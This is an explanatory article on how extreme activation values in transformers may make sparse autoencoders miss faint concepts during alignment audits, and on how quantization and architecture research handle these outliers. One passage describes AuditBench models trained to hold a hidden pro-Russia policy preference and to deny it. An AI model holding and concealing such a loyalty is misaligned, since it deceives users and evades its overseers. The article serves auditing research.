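# Do extreme activation values make sparse autoencoders miss faint, safety-relevant features?

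## How a sparse autoencoder selects features, and how it can miss one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a larger model's internal activations, which are long lists of unlabelled numbers, from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to make those activations readable. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has a direction, and a strength on each token. In good cases, it fires on one recognisable topic. Some researchers read these features in alignment audits, which check a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. But activations contain a few values far larger than the rest, and most rules for training and reading SAEs favour large values. Do SAEs therefore miss weakly represented concepts, including some that auditors need?

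*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 language models with implanted behaviours for testing auditing tools. One behaviour, Secret Loyalty, is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and extra training made the models reluctant to admit it. Suppose an auditor runs an SAE on such a model and finds no feature for the preference. The auditor's prompts may never have touched on policy, so the preference left no trace, or the dictionary may have missed a trace that was there. The auditor can't tell which from the empty search alone.

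### Activation vectors and their length

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

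Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the attention module, which moves information between tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Because layers only add to the stream, a large value from an early layer stays there until a later layer adds its opposite.

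An activation vector $x$ holds the values of the residual stream at one layer for one token. It has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Its length is $\|x\| = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Because the coordinates are squared, a few large values can dominate the length. If one of 4,096 coordinates equals 1,000 and the others all equal 1, that coordinate accounts for 99.6% of the squared length.

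The vector's length affects the model's computation much less than this suggests. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) points out that most modern transformers rescale the vector to a standard length just before each attention module or MLP processes it. An SAE on the residual stream receives the vector before this rescaling, at its original length.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Individual coordinates or neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have coordinates and store them as overlapping directions. If only a few concepts are present on any one token, a large dictionary of directions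 with few active at a time could separate them.

An SAE with $n$ features does this in three steps:

$$a_i = w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i u_i$$

The encoder computes a score $a_i$ for feature $i$ using a weight vector $w_i$ (the feature's encoder row), an offset $c_i$, and a bias $b$ that recentres the input $x$. The sparsity rule $\sigma$ turns the scores $a$ into activations $z$, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction $u_i$ by its activation $z_i$ and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, plus a sparsity penalty for some choices of $\sigma$. Training usually holds every $u_i$ at length 1, so that $z_i$ measures how much the feature contributes.

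An SAE selects features without using any labels. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) uses the word "feature" only for what an SAE has learned, and notes that a feature need not be interpretable. A concept is something the language model represents, whether or not any feature matches it.

The inner product in $a_i$ equals $\|w_i\| \, \|x - b\| \cos(w_i, x - b)$, so the score already depends on the vector's length as well as how well it lines up with the feature. With an encoder row of length 1 and no offset, a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.6 scores 6, while a vector of length 100 with a cosine of only 0.1 scores 10.

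### Four sparsity rules

| Rule | Which activations survive | Penalty in the loss | Where size enters, besides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | every positive score | $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ | the penalty |
| TopK | the $k$ highest scores on each token | none | the ranking within a token |
| BatchTopK | the $Bk$ highest scores in a batch of $B$ tokens | none | the ranking across tokens; after training, one threshold for all features |
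| JumpReLU | every score above the feature's own threshold $\theta_i$ | $\lambda$ times the number of active features | the threshold |

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Whether the autoencoder keeps a weakly represented concept depends on how small a contribution can be before the rule removes it.

In a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, suppose a concept contributes an amount $s$ along a direction that one feature matches exactly, and nothing else is active. If the feature's activation is $z$, the loss is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero when $s$ is $\lambda/2$ or less. So every activation comes out too small, an effect known as shrinkage, and the faintest disappear. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attributed this to using one number both to detect a feature and to estimate its strength. Their Gated SAE separates the two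 tasks and penalises only detection.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, went on to penalize every active feature by the same amount, however strong it is. In the one-feature case, keeping an activation of size $s$ removes $s^2$ from the squared error and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss only when $s$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Training moves the threshold according to the same comparison, using scores close to it. Scores above the threshold pass through at full strength, which avoids shrinkage, but scores below it are still set to zero.

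TopK keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each token, so it has no fixed threshold. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for $k$. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. They list among its advantages that it sets small activations to zero, which made random examples of a feature firing easier to tie to a single meaning. This makes typical features easier to interpret, but it can also remove a faint concept, which may be one of those small activations.

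Within a single token, vector length alone doesn't change a TopK ranking, apart from the effect of the offsets, because $\|x - b\|$ multiplies every feature's inner product by the same factor. A huge value in one coordinate does distort the ranking, because it turns the whole vector toward that coordinate and raises the score of every feature whose encoder row points partly in that direction. Encoder rows of unequal length also distort the ranking, which is one reason Naihin and Stambler expect problems even when each token has its own ranking.

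Under BatchTopK the common factor no longer cancels, because scores are ranked together across tokens and a long vector raises all of its token's scores. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, designed the rule so that complicated tokens could have more features than simple ones. The number ranged from one feature on some tokens to more than 80 on others, with the start-of-text token at the low end. After training, they replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold, which was the smallest surviving activation in each batch, averaged over many batches. A faint concept must then exceed a threshold that depends partly on the other tokens in those batches.

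### Fraction of variance unexplained

The standard measure of how well an SAE rebuilds its input is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always returned the mean vector would score 1. Papers often report $1 - \mathrm{FVU}$ instead and call it "variance explained".

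FVU pools the squared error from all directions and all tokens. If a concept accounts for 0.01% of the variance, the reconstruction can omit it completely and raise FVU by only 0.0001, which is too small to notice. A low FVU also doesn't guarantee interpretable features. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly and have no structure worth studying.

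### Four stages at which a concept can be lost

Even if the model represents the concept on the auditor's prompts, the dictionary or the person reading it can miss the concept at four points.

The SAE may never have learned a feature for the concept. Its dictionary is finite, and training fills it with the features that most reduce reconstruction error. The sparsity rule also limits the shapes the SAE can capture, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed on synthetic clusters of points in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* ReLU and JumpReLU features, which fire on one side of a flat boundary, did badly on a concept that no flat boundary could separate from its neighbours. TopK left large errors on concepts that needed more than $k$ dimensions. Whether the SAE learns a feature for a concept can also depend on the random start of training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse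 Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries from different random starts on the same activations in each of five models. Only 47–63% of features had a close match in another run.

Or the feature may be dead, meaning it never activates on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. A feature is dead-by-ReLU if its score is negative on every input, and dead-by-TopK if its score is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ highest. In both cases, the feature's encoder weights receive no gradient from the reconstruction error, so training on that error cannot revive the feature.

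In practice, Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, so a working feature for a sufficiently rare concept would also count as dead. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of features die. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on the leftover error. With these changes, only 7% of features were dead in the 16-million-feature dictionary. It is hard to tell a dead feature from a missing one, because a feature that never fires gives no evidence of what it stands for, even though its direction $u_i$ might still point along the concept.

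At the third stage, the feature is alive and fires in other contexts, but it isn't selected on the tokens that matter. With $k = 64$, a feature that ranks seventieth is absent from the output. A feature can also go unselected because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction, which Barez and colleagues call feature absorption. This kind of loss is the easiest to undo, because the score still exists before the sparsity rule deletes it. The usual quality checks can miss the loss for the same reason. When Gao and colleagues tested whether single features could predict 61 labelled concepts, they used the scores from before selection, so a feature could pass without ever appearing in the list that an auditor sees.

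Finally, the feature may fire on the right token but rank too low for anyone to see it. For each of 50 generic investigation prompts, the SAE tool in *AuditBench* computed the top 50 features at each token. It then dropped every position where a language model judged that the features had no common theme, because the raw output was too long and noisy for the investigating agent to use. This filter could discard an informative feature if the other 49 at its position were unrelated. SAEs gave the agent little benefit overall in that benchmark, but we can't tell from the overall success rate at which stage the evidence was lost, or whether the agent saw it and failed to use it.

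An auditor with labelled examples of the concept could tell these cases apart. They could train a simple classifier on the raw activations to check whether the model represents the concept, then compare the classifier's direction with those in the dictionary to find any matching feature. That feature's scores and rank would show whether the autoencoder selected it. But an auditor looking for a preference that nobody has described has no such examples.

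Researchers disagree about how much of this loss to blame on extreme values. Simon and colleagues and Naihin and Stambler give evidence that extreme values crowd out features, by determining in advance which ones can fire or by filling places in the dictionary with features that track vector length. Delisle and Tan argue that extreme values hide what is missing, because an SAE can rebuild one dominant direction almost perfectly and achieve an excellent FVU while leaving much of the remaining variance unexplained. Another view is that standard preprocessing already deals with the problem, since many developers subtract a mean and rescale each vector before passing it to the SAE. Rarity and faintness alone may also explain the misses, because learning a concept that seldom appears, or adds little when it does, barely lowers the squared error that training minimises.

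## Where extreme activations arise and how quantization research tames them

Engineers ran into extreme activation values before SAE researchers did, because they interfere with quantization. Quantizing a model means storing its numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. A common 8-bit scheme takes the largest absolute value in a vector, divides the range from zero to that value into 127 equal steps, and rounds every entry to the nearest step. When all the entries are near 1, a step is about 0.008 and rounding does little harm. If one entry is 1,000, the step grows to about 7.9, and every entry below about 3.9, including all those near 1, rounds to zero.

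The same vector causes no trouble at full precision, so a model can work well with extreme values that go unnoticed. *LLM.int8()* (2022) searched for these values in transformers of up to 13 billion parameters. In the large models they were systematic, and occurred either in most layers or in none. The paper calls the affected coordinates "outlier features", an older use of "feature" that is unrelated to SAE features.

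### Four kinds of outlier

Researchers now use "outlier" for four different things. These often occur together, but a remedy for one can leave another untouched.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are large on many tokens. The criterion in *LLM.int8()* is an absolute value above 6 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted the coordinates that met this criterion in more than 90 of 100 text sequences. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B.

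A massive activation is a single number at one coordinate and one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. The largest was 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and above 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appeared only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Neither coordinate was among the model's 10 outlier dimensions.

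A high-norm token is one whose whole activation vector is unusually long. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tracked the length of the first token's vector across the layers of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The length typically grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers.

Finally, one direction can hold most of the variance in a model's activations. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which activations vary most, and the PC1 share is the fraction of the total variance along it. Delisle and Tan measured this share at the middle layer of several models, on passages of up to 128 tokens, with and without the first token.

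| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first token left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Massive activations produce high-norm tokens. If the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B sit on the same token, they give its vector a norm of about 3,040. The other 4,094 coordinates would give a norm of about 13 if each had the median magnitude of 0.2.

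A single high-norm token can in turn create a dominant direction, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. Along that direction, the vectors have a total squared length of $M + \alpha R$. The dominant direction is the one with the largest total, so its share of the whole must satisfy

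$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

If 127 vectors have length 1 and one has length 100, then $M = 10{,}000$ and $R = 127$. The dominant direction holds at least 98.7% of the squared length, even if no other vector points in that direction.

The proof measures length from zero, while the PC1 share measures it from the average activation. The difference is small when one vector among many is long, but large when a coordinate equals 50 on every token, because that coordinate lengthens every vector without adding to the variance.

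When Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors in Qwen3-8B, the PC1 share at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. With 128-token passages, 0.8% is about one token per passage. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the first token accounts for the dominant direction, as the table shows. In Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models, the direction stays dominant without the first token, so tokens at other positions must contribute to it too.

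This also explains why published maximum activations can seem to conflict. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded maximums of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They collected activations at chosen words. Llama's tokenizer puts a start-of-text token before the sentence, so their sample never included the position where most of Llama's extreme values occur.

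### From an early layer to an attention sink

The dominant direction emerges during training. Delisle and Tan found that the PC1 share in Pythia-160M was 5% in the embeddings, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3 (counting from 0). It stayed above 87% through layer 8 and fell to 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, it did not exceed about 5% at any layer.

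Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the large values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early layers, mostly to their MLPs. These models use an MLP of the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged. On the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU changes almost nothing, so the MLP multiplies one linear function of $h$ by another. For the few output coordinates that become massive, a single direction $s$ dominates this product:

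$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2$$

The constant $\lambda_k$ is very large for these coordinates. Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output. The coordinates share almost the same $s$, so they become massive together and keep a fixed ratio. The four largest values that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These fit the pattern, forming two pairs with a ratio of about 1.7 each.

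The first token aligns with $s$ so reliably because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, the same in every prompt, and the model can learn weights that always turn it toward $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item in first position and found that at least 98% of them developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

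*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations emerge within a single layer in LLaMA2 but accumulate over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models without this type of MLP, or with no MLPs at all, massive activations still appeared, though they were smaller where the replacement layers could only build them up gradually.

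Later layers add only small amounts to those coordinates, so the values persist until another layer cancels them near the end of the network.

In between, normalization turns the long vectors into nearly constant inputs. Llama's version divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. In the LLaMA2-7B example, this reduces 2,622 to about 55, 1,547 to about 33, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004. The attention module therefore receives two large numbers in a fixed ratio and almost nothing else, whatever the token was.

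An attention head can direct unneeded attention to such a constant input. Its attention weights over the available tokens always sum to 1, so it must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Many heads learn to attend to the first token, which contributes almost nothing to their output. Interpretability researchers call such a token an attention sink. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onward, one layer after those activations appeared.

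Two interventions support this order of events. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first MLP of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token. The share of heads in the affected layers that used that token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero, and the token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others. Delisle and Tan removed only the PC1 part from the output of one early MLP in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average loss per token rose from 2.6 to 10.9, close to the 11.8 of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Removing a random direction changed nothing. Qwen-2.5-7B broke down in the same way, but removing any single MLP's contribution hardly affected GPT-2 or the Gemma models.

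*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes that attention sinks result from the amplification of the first token, rather than from the rule that attention weights sum to 1. This explanation fits models that already have massive activations, but it doesn't hold for transformers in general, because models trained with different normalization can have many sinks without massive activations.

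### What the optimizer contributes

None of this explains why the extreme values sit in a few single coordinates. The transformer's architecture treats all directions in the residual stream almost alike, so a model could store the same long vector spread evenly over thousands of coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, traced the concentration in single coordinates to Adam, the standard optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. Because this scaling is applied separately to each coordinate, it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, report that Elhage and colleagues also ruled out normalization and limited numerical precision as causes.

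McClendon and colleagues report that Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in their work on outlier-safe pretraining, replaced Adam with an optimizer that favours no coordinates and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. But removing the preference for single coordinates doesn't necessarily remove long vectors. The first token could still have a high norm spread over many coordinates, and its direction could still dominate the variance. A test for unusually large coordinates alone would miss this.

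McClendon and colleagues followed massive activations through training and found that chance determines which coordinates carry them. Three copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinates in common. Within one run, the eventual top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the first token's squared length grew from 55% to 99%.

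Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, limits how large extreme activations become. In a small model that McClendon and colleagues trained with different amounts of decay, the peak size varied roughly as $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same tendency at 7 billion parameters, where turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 without improving performance.

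Adam also helps the large values persist despite this decay. McClendon and colleagues measured how strongly the loss pushed the relevant weights to grow, relative to their size. Before Adam's rescaling, the push was about 0.0001, far below the decay strength of 0.01. The rescaling amplified the small but persistent gradient enough to exceed the decay.

### By-product or necessity?

Once a model has learned to use massive activations, it needs them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, mean accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict text at all. Setting four ordinary values to zero did no damage. Replacing the massive activations with their averages also did no damage, and accuracy stayed at 69%. So the model uses them as constants, much as a linear layer uses its bias term.

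Delisle and Tan obtained a similar result for PC1 in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing each token's PC1 value with the overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but using the average for that token's position left it at 2.60. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position averages still raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, as one would expect if its long vectors occur at varying positions.

The argument that massive activations are a by-product comes from models trained without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. In the table below, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

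| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each attention module and MLP | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head, computed from the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
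| Gate on each attention head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

The changes to normalization kept the attention sinks but removed most of the extreme activations' magnitude, without worsening perplexity. The extra normalization limits how much any one layer can add to the residual stream. The bounded function treats each coordinate separately, so a huge value can no longer suppress the others.

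A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so the model can reduce that output directly. When the gate depended on the current token's vector, both sinks and massive activations nearly disappeared. A fixed gate reduced them much less. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks are a learned substitute for gating that lets a model switch off a head depending on the context.

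Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, defends the opposite view with an experiment on the residual stream. An ordinary stream holds both the model's working memory and its final answer. If massive activations exist only to keep something stable in this shared stream, a separate channel for the answer should make them unnecessary. Vemula gave small models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, one stream that layers could overwrite and a protected one that they could only add to. By the end of training, the output came from the protected stream alone.

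An outlier still appeared in the protected stream. In the 290-million-parameter model, the stream's most prominent coordinate was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average token. Pushing the model to write to the stream more sparingly raised that ratio to 4.7. But the outlier was much weaker overall than in an ordinary model, with an average size 7 times that of the median coordinate rather than 28 times.

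This is evidence against the explanation that massive activations arise because a single stream has to do two jobs. It is weaker evidence that models need massive activations, for two reasons. First, the leading coordinate in Vemula's ordinary 290-million-parameter model was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so it is an outlier dimension, not a massive activation as Sun, Chen and colleagues define it. Second, normalizing the queries and keys in an otherwise standard model lowered the ratio to 6.8 and removed the concentration on the first token, with about the same perplexity.

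McClendon and colleagues tested whether extreme activations also limit gradients during training. Normalization divides the gradient flowing back through it by the activation vector's overall size. Many later tokens attend to the first token, so their gradients add up there, and a large vector keeps the total small. When they deleted large coordinates one at a time, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the vector's overall size, as this account predicts. The largest coordinate mattered only through its contribution to that size.

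Together, the experiments suggest that models need some way to switch off attention heads, and that models with the standard design usually use massive activations to do it. A different design can provide another way. Anyone studying an existing model with massive activations has to leave them in place, because deleting them breaks the model.

### Remedies

Older quantization methods keep the extreme values and change the arithmetic around them. *LLM.int8()* uses mixed precision, multiplying the outlier coordinates separately at 16-bit precision and rounding only the rest to 8 bits. For the vector with one entry of 1,000, this brings the rounding step back down from 7.9 to about 0.008. The drawback is the second multiplication at higher precision.

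SmoothQuant rescales each coordinate. It divides coordinate $j$ of the activation by a constant $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves the product unchanged:

$$\sum_j W_{ij}x_j = \sum_j (s_j W_{ij})\,(x_j / s_j)$$

With $s_j = \sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, the large entry drops to about 32 and the step to 0.25, so entries near 1 can be represented with modest error. The matching weights grow 32-fold and become harder to round. Because $s_j$ is the same for every token, this scaling works better for an outlier dimension than for a massive activation. If the coordinate is huge on only one token, dividing by $s_j$ also shrinks its ordinary values on every other token.

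QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the activation vector and apply the reverse rotation to the weights, which again leaves the product unchanged. QuaRot uses fixed rotations that mix all coordinates evenly, while SpinQuant learns its rotations. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, an even rotation spreads one entry of 1,000 across all of them, contributing about 16 to each. If the other entries are near 1 with mixed signs, they add roughly 1 to each, so the largest value is about 20 and the quantization step about 0.16. The rotation removes the outlier dimension, but it preserves lengths and angles, so high-norm tokens keep their norm and the PC1 share doesn't change.

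Other methods deal with the sink tokens directly. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping the stored keys and values of these tokens at full precision, which takes little extra memory because the tokens are few. Son, Park and colleagues (2024) added a prefix to the text to serve as the sink, so that later tokens are less likely to develop extreme values.

These techniques were still in use in 2026. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list mixed precision, separate scales for each token, shifting and rotation among the methods that low-precision models require, and note that outliers also make training in 4-bit formats harder. Apart from the added prefix, the methods don't change the full-precision model's computation, so an SAE trained on its residual stream would receive the same extreme values.

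Changes to pretraining can remove extreme activation values, but only from new models. The largest model shown to avoid them through a different optimizer, trained by Park and colleagues, had 1.4 billion parameters. Gated attention, another such change, has moved beyond demonstrations and is used in Qwen3.5, a family of openly released models.

Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid. Most of its layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, and every fourth layer uses full attention. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in hybrids rise just before each full-attention layer. In one model they traced closely, one layer wrote a large value at a token, and the next layer used that token as an attention sink and then cancelled the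 value. The values persisted more between peaks in models with more full-attention layers. In hybrids with 1.3 billion parameters, activations between two peaks averaged 7% to 27% of peak height when one layer in 12 used full attention, depending on the type of linear attention, and 78% to 93% when one in three did.

Hybrid models also depend on these values. Su and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates of the first token before every full-attention layer in six small models, and mean accuracy on ten tasks fell from 52% to 29%. In the two models where they also tested deleting four random coordinates instead, retrieval accuracy stayed near normal.

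Gates on the full-attention layers sharply reduced the peaks but did not eliminate them in the hybrids that Su and colleagues trained. They also found peaks in all 12 public hybrid models they examined, which ranged from 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters and included the gated Qwen3.5 models.

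## View one: extreme values decide which features are learned and selected

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on a wide range of models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the dead share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Because the SAE settings were the same, these differences had to come from the activations. A dictionary of 32,000 features with 70% dead has only 9,600 left, so some concepts have to share a feature or have none.

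On this view, extreme values crowd out content features in two ways. Constant offsets, which are coordinates that are large on every token, can determine before training starts which features will ever fire. Long activation vectors can also make features that barely match one token's content outrank features that match another token's content well.

### Constant offsets

Suppose one of 768 coordinates equals 100 on every token, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. At the start of training, the biases are zero and each encoder row is a random direction of length 1, with a typical entry of about 0.036. The large coordinate typically shifts a feature's score up or down by about 3.6, and the shift is the same on every token. The other coordinates, which carry all the information that differs between tokens, move the score by only about 1.

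A feature that starts with an offset of −5 will almost never score above zero. One with an offset of +11 will be among the 64 highest of 8,192 features on nearly every token. One with an offset of +2 usually scores above zero, but it would need about 7 more to reach the top 64, and the content of the text never adds that much. Only features with offsets in a narrow range respond to what the text is about.

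In general, the score splits into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Simon and colleagues define outlier severity as $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ is the vector of each coordinate's standard deviation. In the example, $\gamma$ is $100 / \sqrt{767}$, or about 3.6.

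They use only $\gamma$ to derive the share of features that are dead before training begins. The inner product of a random unit vector with any fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|v\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The shifts therefore have standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ across features, and the signals have standard deviation $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $\sqrt{d}$ and leaves $\gamma$.

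Over $N$ tokens, the strongest signal a feature receives is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. It grows slowly, from 3.7 at 10,000 tokens to 4.8 at a million, so the choice of $N$ matters little. A feature is dead-by-ReLU if its shift lies further below zero than the strongest signal can lift it:

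$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

TopK sets a higher bar than zero. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly the same $k$ features rank highest on every token, namely those with the largest shifts. The lowest of these lies about $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero on the scale of the shifts, which is 2.42 for $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$. A feature never makes the selection if the strongest signal cannot lift it to that bar:

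$$P(\text{dead-by-TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

| Outlier severity $\gamma$ | Score never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (the example) | 12% | 89% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the features in the middle column, because a feature that never scores above zero can't reach the top 64. The TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

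These formulas depend on the mean vector only through its length, so one coordinate with a mean of 1,000 is as harmful as ten coordinates with means of 316. The rotations that help with quantization would not help here, because they spread an offset over more coordinates without changing $\|\mu\|$ or $\|\sigma\|$.

Simon and colleagues distinguish these offsets from the token-level spikes that quantization researchers usually study. A short calculation shows how different they are. Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens share one huge vector of length $M$, and all other vectors are negligible. The mean then has length $pM$, the standard deviations have a combined length of $M\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and $\gamma$ equals $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For one token in 128, $\gamma$ is 0.09, however large $M$ is. So a language model can have massive activations on its first token and still lose almost no features to a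 constant offset.

To test the formulas, Simon and colleagues measured $\gamma$ and the dead share at the start of training in 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when both put the layers in the same order, was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK. It was 1.0 in artificial data with a single outlier coordinate. The curves were the same when the researchers held the mean fixed and changed the spread, so the dead share depends on the ratio of the offset to the spread, not on the offset alone.

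The agreement depends on rescaling every token to a common length before computing $\gamma$. The rescaling is justified because long tokens inflate $\sigma$ without changing which features rank highest on each token. Without it, the correlation reversed to −0.61 in the vision model DINOv3-7B, so a developer who computes $\gamma$ on raw activations could badly underestimate the problem.

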